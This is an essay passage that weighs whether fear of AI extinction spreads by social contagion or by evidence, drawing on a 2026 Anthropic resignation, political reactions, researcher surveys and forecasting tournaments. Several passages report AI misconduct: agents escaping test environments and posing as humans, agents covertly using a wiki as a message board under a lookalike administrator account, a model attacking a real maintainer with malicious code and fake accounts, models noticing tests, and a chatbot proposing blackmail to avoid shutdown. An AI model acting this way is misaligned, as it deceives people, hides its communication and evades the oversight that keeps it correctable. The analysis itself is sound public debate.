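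The thread had more than 115 million views a day later, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), and 169 million by 13 September. paddo calculates that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike got in 2024 when he resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led the team working on controlling superintelligence. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several, so nobody knows how many people read the thread or believed it.

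Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many others hadn't. Novelty can't explain it. Gizmodo called the warning "not-at-all breaking news", and Coxon agreed that he had revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believed. If similar warnings can reach 6 million views one year and 169 million another, view counts are a poor guide to how good the reasons are.

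One difference was that Coxon's colleagues backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet. According to paddo, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said he agreed with most of what Coxon had written, but he also set out how Anthropic would continue developing AI.

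Another difference was the news. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) lists three recent incidents in which AI agents escaped the restricted environments developers were running them in. In one, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. In another, made public only days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. Some of their edits came from an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's but had a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin letter. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because he thinks it credits software with human motives, but he doesn't dispute the events. Anyone who became worried that week may have been reacting to these incidents, to Coxon, or to both.

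The warning also changed as people passed it on. 虎嗅网's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of Ian Duncan's essay on the rationalists, moves the date in Coxon's post from the end of the decade to the end of the century. Such an odd mistake makes copying easy to trace. A Chinese reader who says that Anthropic's staff fear extinction by 2100 probably got the claim from that translation, or from someone who read it, and hasn't seen the original post.

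### The psy-op theory

The same translation reports that more than twenty members of Congress called for action and that Elon Musk called the post a "psy-op" (psychological operation), a deliberate attempt to manipulate what the public believes. David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast made a similar suggestion that week. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that they linked the alarm to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI.

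There is some evidence of organised publicity. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, an article on the conservative site RedState, says that a PR firm was involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If the firm planned the thread, Coxon misled people about how his warning spread, but he could still have believed the warning and taken the firm's advice on when to post it. If the firm only arranged interviews after the thread had spread widely, it did what PR firms normally do for people who suddenly become famous.

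Hubinger and Amodei are a bigger problem for the theory. If Coxon had fabricated his claim about his colleagues, the head of alignment science and the chief executive would have had to join in, just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A cynic can answer that frightening warnings make the product look powerful. Coxon had anticipated this and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left two months before any of his shares vested. That was a real sacrifice, but he kept his equity in OpenAI and had been at Anthropic for only four months.

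Someone can distrust the post without dismissing the danger, as Musk did. He, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the industry leaders who called for AI development to slow down that month.

### Hoaxes, memes and a memo

On 14 September Trump joined in with a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. He described the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

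The Pentagon joined the campaign through its chief technology officer's X account, which posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the official in charge of defence research, told Fox News that a "deep-rooted ideology", which he called "pretty dystopian", lay behind the calls for AI safety. By 17 September Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, was describing a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement's adherents of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. His complaint came from an earlier dispute that had little to do with extinction and concerned how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models.

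The most detailed version of the charge was in a memo that circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House. The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Dario Amodei among those who built the network. It calls his ties to his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot".

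The memo also says that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, though it doesn't directly connect Amodei with the beliefs it lists. White House objections to Amodei seem to have been partly a matter of taste. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting with Trump because, as one told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird".

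People at Anthropic mostly responded by denying the label. Daniela Amodei had told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother has also said he isn't a member. Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These answers don't settle much, because *Time* had found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and people can pick up a belief from a movement without joining it.

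Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism gave a better answer, citing the movement's record of giving to global health. But this was unlikely to persuade the memo's intended readers, since most of the people that money helps are the foreigners who are the subject of the memo's complaints.

### What the officials had by way of evidence

Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and seemed to think the question exposed a plot. But it's at least as natural to conclude that the executives are worried, or that they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more. Sacks offered a motive and a suspicious date. Michael said the concern came from an ideology but, in the remarks Scribner and Forlini quote, didn't say how he knew. None of them identified anyone who had adopted the belief without weighing the reasons for it.

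Calling the concern both a hoax and an ideology also has the same problem as Sacks's earlier charge of regulatory capture, because officials would have to say whether Amodei was lying or sincere.

The memo has the most substance. It wrongly places Amodei at the founding of effective altruism, which Toby Ord and William MacAskill started in Oxford. But the family ties it cites are real, and the word "pipeline" is close to the foundation's own boast that it had jumpstarted the field of AI safety. Journalists had been documenting these ties for years, though, and the ties are as consistent with persuasion as with copying.

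The list of strange beliefs could support a more interesting argument, though the memo doesn't seem to make it. If the same reasoning led effective altruists to worry about both AI and shrimp, and worrying about shrimp is absurd, then the reasoning may be bad. This would be a proper debunking argument, but the premise that worrying about shrimp is absurd is weak. Whether shrimp can suffer is an open question in biology, and how much their suffering matters is a question of values. Neither question has a known answer to judge effective altruists against, and it's hard to see how either bears on whether developers can control a machine that plans better than they do.

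A meme provides even less reason for a belief. Someone who decides AI is harmless because the Pentagon's picture was funny has copied a belief just as much as someone who panicked because a friend shared Coxon's thread.

### What Coxon had heard before

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build general AI, researched the case much more thoroughly than the critics in government did. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the companies with his mind already made up and then timed his departure. In his view, the public was wrong to think that Coxon's work there had suddenly frightened him.

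Goertzel's evidence comes from before Coxon's time at the labs. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to use technology to change politics. The college has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a scholarship of $20,159 for work on the long-term future from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel takes that figure from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, but warns that the exact amount is "online gossip at this point" because the individual records no longer seem to be public. He also notes that 80,000 Hours has long advised talented people to take jobs at the big labs and change them from within.

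If the scholarship is real, Coxon had very probably met the argument about AI before he trained a large model, which makes him a poor example of an engineer who reached the conclusion alone. But a fellowship and a grant don't show how worried he was in 2022, and his career doesn't quite fit Goertzel's account, because pretraining makes models more capable. A convinced doomer might do that work for three years to gain influence, as Goertzel supposes, but someone who found the argument interesting and became alarmed later might also have done it.

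The reasons Coxon gives are mostly recent. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable without human help. He told Axios that models were becoming harder to monitor, that they now recognise when someone is testing them, and that the summer's cyber incidents had made the danger evident. He couldn't have learned about those incidents from a scholarship in 2022. Goertzel would answer that Coxon interpreted the incidents as a doomer would, and he may well have. Other researchers can check whether models behave differently under test, but they can't yet check his forecast of systems that will "revolutionize any field overnight".

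Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which fits poorly with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He added that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" inside the industry about OpenAI and about China, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the staff of these companies have been catching a second belief from one another, that their rivals are dangerous, and this belief makes them build faster.

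Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Duncan, a critic of the rationalists, also accepts that the warning may be sincere. He objects that the people who assess AI and the people they assess belong to one small circle of acquaintances, and he wants compulsory declarations of interest and independent replication. These measures would do more to settle how far to trust Coxon than another search through his old grants.

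Coxon's most quoted claim, that people inside the labs believed AI could kill everyone, doesn't depend on how he came to his own view. He only had to report honestly what he had seen and heard, and Hubinger and Amodei confirmed the claim.

### The paid videos

Groups worried about AI had been trying to reach the public for some time before Coxon succeeded. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described their efforts in April 2026. Donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, and some groups now wanted to reach everyone else through professional video creators.

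ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 total views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It then paid established creators. One collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the popular science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of the content they made in that time was about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

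The fellowship is the most direct documented attempt to spread the belief from person to person, and it openly relied on more than argument. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot had suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found buried in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. He has since moved towards stories about AI takeover, because storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion".

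Changing the video's title did not improve its evidence, so the evidence can't explain the extra viewers. They clicked because the new title contained a frightening word. This helps explain how the subject spreads, but it doesn't show what those viewers believed after ten minutes of watching.

Hank Green, who fronts *SciShow*, took ControlAI's money for the show and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his own channel. He still told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

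The paid work was also small in scale. ControlAI's two big successes drew 3.4 million views in total, and Coxon's thread got about fifty times as many in five days. The true ratio is probably lower, because the two platforms count views differently and scrolling past a post means less than clicking on a video. Even so, a campaign of sponsored videos can't be the main reason people were talking about extinction in September, though it may have made some of them readier to believe Coxon.

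### What 63% of Americans think

Shortly after the administration began its campaign, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans believed AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini cites the figure as a sign that public feeling against AI had grown while officials were trying to calm it.

One poll can't show growth, and Forlini gives the figure without the question's exact wording, the sample size or an earlier result from the same pollster. "Moderate" could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a thousand to another. The polls on SB 1047 had already shown how much a question's wording can affect the answers.

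The closest earlier measurement is research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. By April it had found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The two results don't show that Americans became frightened over the summer, because Seismic asked people to rank their worries, while Politico asked how large one of them was. Someone who considers extinction a moderate risk and losing her job nearly certain would put extinction last in April and still be among the 63% in September, without having changed her mind.

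If concern did rise after Coxon's post, some people will have been copying others, becoming worried because everyone they knew was sharing it. Others will have learned something from it. A voter might have assumed that talk of extinction came from cranks and that the engineers knew better. If she gave AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and thought engineers three times as likely to be frightened if the danger was real as if it wasn't, it would be sensible for her to defer to them and raise her estimate to 25% on learning that they were frightened.

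Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are relevant here, though not in the way the White House memo uses them. The company has always attracted people who were already worried about AI, and Hubinger came from MIRI. Even if the danger isn't real, then, fear among its staff is less surprising than the voter assumed. If frightened engineers are only one and a half times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, her estimate should go from 10% to about 14%. She would need to know about these ties to make that correction, and many of the people who saw Coxon's post can't have known. The calls from Altman and Hassabis for a slowdown should move her estimate part of the way back up, since neither runs a company that grew out of effective altruism to the same degree.

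Polls would show the same rise in concern whether people had copied a mood or deferred to the engineers' judgement, but a pollster could test which had happened. Half the respondents could read a short, accurate account of Coxon's earlier links to effective altruism and of how Anthropic recruits, while the other half read something irrelevant. The account should make people somewhat less worried if they had been relying on the engineers' judgement, but it would give them no particular reason to worry less if they had picked up a mood.

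However the 63% formed their view, it adds almost no evidence that AI is dangerous. If a hundred million people raise their estimates because of one man's report about his colleagues, a senator who cites the resulting poll is still relying on that one report.

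## What people outside these networks believe, and how they came to it

Worried researchers mainly reply to the contagion charge by saying that people with no ties to rationalists or effective altruists have come to the same view. This reply works only if a fair number of outsiders hold the view and didn't get it from insiders. Public polls can't settle that, because the best-known one followed warnings from industry figures, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). AI researchers are a better test because they can judge the technology for themselves.

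### Warnings from before the networks

The idea is much older than the communities accused of spreading it. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". He took the image from Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made the argument more precise in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that people who start a machine they can't easily interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, at draughts. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own, and the dispute over whether AI is only a tool also dates from this exchange.

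In a 1965 paper on self-improving machines, Jack Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, so the two aren't fully independent sources, though Wiener comes closer to being independent of them.

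These warnings show that a mathematician could think of the danger without social ties to Berkeley. Today's believers may not have reached the idea independently, though, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom both read Good and passed his idea on to thousands of other people.

By 2015 skeptics were saying that nobody who worked on AI took the risk seriously. In May of that year Scott Alexander answered with a list of AI researchers who did, including Stuart Russell, Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton. The list disproved the claim, but Alexander had gone looking for worried people, so it couldn't show how common they were. Some of the researchers also had ties to each other or to the networks. Legg credits Yudkowsky with his own choice of career, and he wrote his doctorate under Hutter at a Swiss institute that Schmidhuber helped to run.

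### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the last two rounds. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered to pay them, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

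All respondents estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The share who gave at least a 10% chance depended on which question they got.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 38% |
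| AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 51% |

The median answer was 10% for the last question and 5% for the others. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the last probability shouldn't be higher than the second. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may account for the gap. Still, few of them can have calculated their answers carefully.

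Other answers were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but not at every job until 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave examples of unlikely events.

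The survey is therefore poor evidence that the risk is 5%, but much better evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss it. Still, 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, which doesn't fit the picture of a frightened community. And 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, so many researchers apparently accept something like the skeptics' account of why other people worry.

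Contagion doesn't easily explain how surveyed AI researchers' answers changed between 2022 and 2023. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median estimate stayed at 5%, where it had been in 2016. If researchers were catching the fear from each other or from the news, it would most likely have risen in that interval, when ChatGPT came out, two widely signed letters warned about AI, and newspapers covered the subject heavily. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the original two answered much like the rest. The researchers hadn't ignored the news, because over the same period their forecast date for machines that outperform people at everything moved 13 years closer.

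### Who asked, and who answered

AI Impacts belongs to the network whose influence is in question. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, paid for the research. The acknowledgements include Tallinn, William MacAskill, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections to the AI Impacts survey result. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took a doomer's perspective. Some asked him to assume that somebody would eventually build machines better than people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey never said how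 AI was supposed to cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

Grace's piece is some evidence that she is fair, but the bigger worry is that people like Dietterich didn't respond. Only 15% of those invited did, so the field as a whole could hold very different views. In the survey, 38% gave extinction at least a 10% chance. If everyone who didn't answer would have given it less than that, the share would fall to about 6% of the field.

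AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think the bias is much smaller. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. A tiny informal poll suggested that roughly 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents were like the people who answered, the 38% would fall only to about 35%.

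AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5% too, so campaigners for AI safety can't have produced that figure by answering in large numbers. But the figure is less valuable coming from people who had barely thought about the question. They hadn't worked out an answer themselves, even if they hadn't copied one from a tight circle of friends, and their 5% may mean no more than "can't rule it out".

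### The same field, asked by outsiders

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London with no stake in the AI safety movement asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 answers and found that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named about three times as often. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 5% named hype.

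O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. It doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry most about misinformation. AI Impacts' own respondents rated false information the most concerning of eleven possible problems, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Both surveys are consistent with a field in which many people think a catastrophe is possible but few consider it their biggest worry.

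The London survey also has a non-response problem. The team emailed 99,516 authors and reports a 7.6% response rate, but that rate counts everyone who started the survey. The answers it analysed came from about 4% of those emailed. Among respondents who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it was inevitable. So the disagreement is partly about what AI will be able to do, and people can disagree about that without ever having discussed extinction with anyone.

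AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the FAQ lists the results as still to come. Researchers do seem to have become more worried since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

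Such answers also became harder to interpret after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Nine days later, Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that mathematicians had expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of development. Mathematicians are well placed to notice how quickly AI is improving at mathematics, but they had also read that week's news.

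### Knowing the words

If the argument for concern is good, people who understand it should be more worried than those who don't. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 replies. Field asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the claim in that argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to resist shutdown. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

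Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated or that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

However, the correlations were only −0.23 and −0.30, so familiarity accounted for about 5% and 9% of the variation in those opinions. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of all respondents thought they should.

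The ten or so safety researchers in the sample may have produced much of the pattern. Most of them came from the AI safety fellowship that supported the survey. As a group, their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. If they also rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, and familiarity varied about as much as opinion, they alone could create a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether they did.

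Even a strong correlation between knowing the arguments about AI risk and worrying about it would have more than one possible explanation. People may learn about instrumental convergence, find it convincing and start to worry. Or people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to read about it, just as believers in astrology presumably know more than other people about star charts. Social contagion would produce the same correlation, because a student who joins a safety group can pick up both the vocabulary and the opinion from friends there.

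Selection of this kind can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event before anyone had spoken. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The Harvard question was worded a little differently and was asked more than two years later, but with a gap that large, much of the difference must come from who chose to attend.

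Field tried to get around selection with an experiment that randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts and had them rate the same statements before and after reading. One text was by Stuart Russell, one was a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, one was an older warning about technology in general, and the last was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. This is evidence against the idea that people become afraid just from reading alarming material, and equally against the idea that skeptics would be persuaded if they read the argument. But only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the five-point scale. Five minutes is also little time to consider the possibility of human extinction.

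### A stranger with an argument

In early 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers at length. Most had published at leading conferences. Each heard the standard arguments for existential risk from AI and gave an opinion of them. Most of the social pressures that critics blame for contagion were absent, since the researchers were talking to a stranger and would not lose housemates, salary or status by disagreeing.

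Many of the people Gates interviewed rejected some or all of the arguments, for varied reasons. Field compiled a list of the most common objections from 42 of the transcripts, including that human-level AI is too far off to worry about, that AI will remain a tool without goals, and that people can always switch it off. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

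About half of a group of busy researchers reported that a single conversation had changed how they thought, with little social pressure to say so beyond politeness towards the interviewer. Some of that change must have come from the content. But a change in someone's beliefs doesn't necessarily mean they became worried about extinction, and no comparison group heard a flawed version of the argument.

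Gates also noticed that the researchers preferred material written by other machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. They may have wanted better evidence, or trusted people like themselves more. If the second is true, outsiders are also influenced by who is speaking, and a researcher who ignores an Oxford philosopher might accept the same claim from a colleague.

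### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people from inside and outside these networks to make forecasts and try to persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Over four months they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

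After months of discussion, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% for the AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% for general existential-risk experts. That last group had only 15 people, so its median may be the highest by chance. The gap between the superforecasters and the experts as a whole is harder to attribute to chance, and the discussion did little to narrow it.

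The experts were also more likely to have been to an effective altruism meetup (about 42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). A critic could say that they had brought the movement's opinion with them. But the experts were more pessimistic about other dangers too. They gave nuclear war a 0.55% chance of causing extinction, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and their estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Whatever made the experts more pessimistic seems to have applied to extinction in general. It could be the influence of the movement, which worries about all these risks, but people who expect disasters may also choose to study them.

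In the institute's 2024 follow-up exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI, eight weeks of work moved the concerned side's median estimate by only five percentage points and the skeptics' hardly at all. The two sides were much closer about the distant future than about this century. When asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the probability at about 30% and the concerned side at about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become dangerous.

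These results fit poorly with a simple contagion account. The superforecasters spent months in contact with worried people who were clever, well informed and paid to be convincing, and ended about as unworried as they began, so contact alone evidently doesn't transmit the belief. A defender of the contagion account can answer that the participants met mostly online and kept their own friends, whereas a newcomer to Berkeley has to live among the people who disagree with her. That is a fair point, and it narrows the account, since the belief would then spread through dependence on a group and not simply through hearing about it.

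The results are also a problem for anyone who thinks the arguments should convince every open-minded person. Superforecasters have excellent records, and they heard the case at length. Either the case is weaker than its supporters think, or the superforecasters missed its force because of a habit of mind, such as relying on how rarely similar things have happened before.

Later scoring gives a little support to the second possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at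 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Underestimating how fast AI improves is not the same as underestimating how dangerous it is, but the skeptics in the follow-up had relied on the view that powerful AI was a long way off, and that view now looks less plausible.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

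The most famous outsiders are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. Both began warning of AI catastrophe in spring 2023.

Hinton left Google that May and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In interviews he gave technical reasons for changing his mind. He had been trying to design computers that worked more like the brain, and had come to think that digital systems had a large advantage over it. Thousands of copies of the same model can each learn something different and then share it all at once, which people can't do. Language models also seemed to know far more than any person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He had also been impressed that Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke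 was funny.

Hinton had heard the argument for concern long before 2023. *The New Yorker* reported that at a scientific meeting in London in 2015, he told Nick Bostrom that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and called himself hopeless about the outcome. But he didn't expect AI to get that far before 2070. Contact with one of the movement's central figures thus left him in broad agreement but not very worried for eight years. He became more worried in 2023, after the models improved, mainly because he now expected AI to get that far sooner.

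Bengio wrote in April 2023 that he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and that a year earlier he probably wouldn't have. He pointed to systems that could already pass for human in conversation. That July he told a US Senate panel that human-level AI, which he had thought decades or even centuries away, might come within a few years or decades. He later wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm. If he's right, social pressure pushed most AI researchers towards complacency.

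Hinton and Bengio both had ties to people who already worried about AI catastrophe. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had been Hinton's student. David Krueger, who was warning about catastrophe years before it was respectable in machine learning, took his doctorate at Bengio's institute in Montreal. Hinton and Bengio have also known each other for decades and were looking at the same few models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

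LeCun's case suggests a limit to how much friendship explains. He worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and alongside Bengio at Bell Labs, and he saw the same models they did, yet he still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below that of an asteroid strike. His friends of forty years did not persuade him. Nor did the evidence of 2023, which therefore can't have been clear enough to convince every expert who saw it. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, and its financial stake in AI may have influenced him, but Hinton had spent ten years at Google and still became concerned.

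Hinton's example also shows how deference can lower an estimate. He usually gives AI a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity, but in 2024 he said his own impression was above 50% and that he had adjusted it because other people he knew thought the risk was smaller. His public figure therefore reflects their views as well as his own.

The two men's accounts are more consistent with learning from evidence than with copying other people. Both men had known the argument for years, changed their minds when a particular premise changed, and gave reasons that other researchers could dispute. But the accounts are self-reported, and people seldom remember being influenced by their friends.

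### Misconduct that other people can examine

Hinton and Bengio were extrapolating from models that had done nothing very alarming. By 2026 there was more evidence. That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It warned that AI's abilities might outpace people's capacity to understand or control it. The number of signatures is weak evidence, but some signatories added their own reasons. Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for ten years, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions.

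The same month, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model went outside the test, submitting malicious code to a real software project and making fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. When asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is directly relevant to the argument for concern, because the model could evidently recognise the harm and went ahead with its task anyway. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

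The institute's result doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the future, which matters because a skeptic might expect its staff, some of whom came from AI safety organisations, to see danger everywhere. Researchers who dismiss the worry can build a similar scenario, change one instruction at a time and count how often a model attacks. They can also dispute what the count means, because the testers had asked for hacking and removed the safeguards, and because a model that bullies a volunteer programmer is very far from one that could disempower humanity.

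One of the findings is itself ambiguous. Newer Claude models attacked less often, as people would hope if training were working, but they also said more often that they were being tested, as Yudkowsky would expect of a dangerous system. Experiments that make a test harder for the model to recognise could help to distinguish between these explanations.

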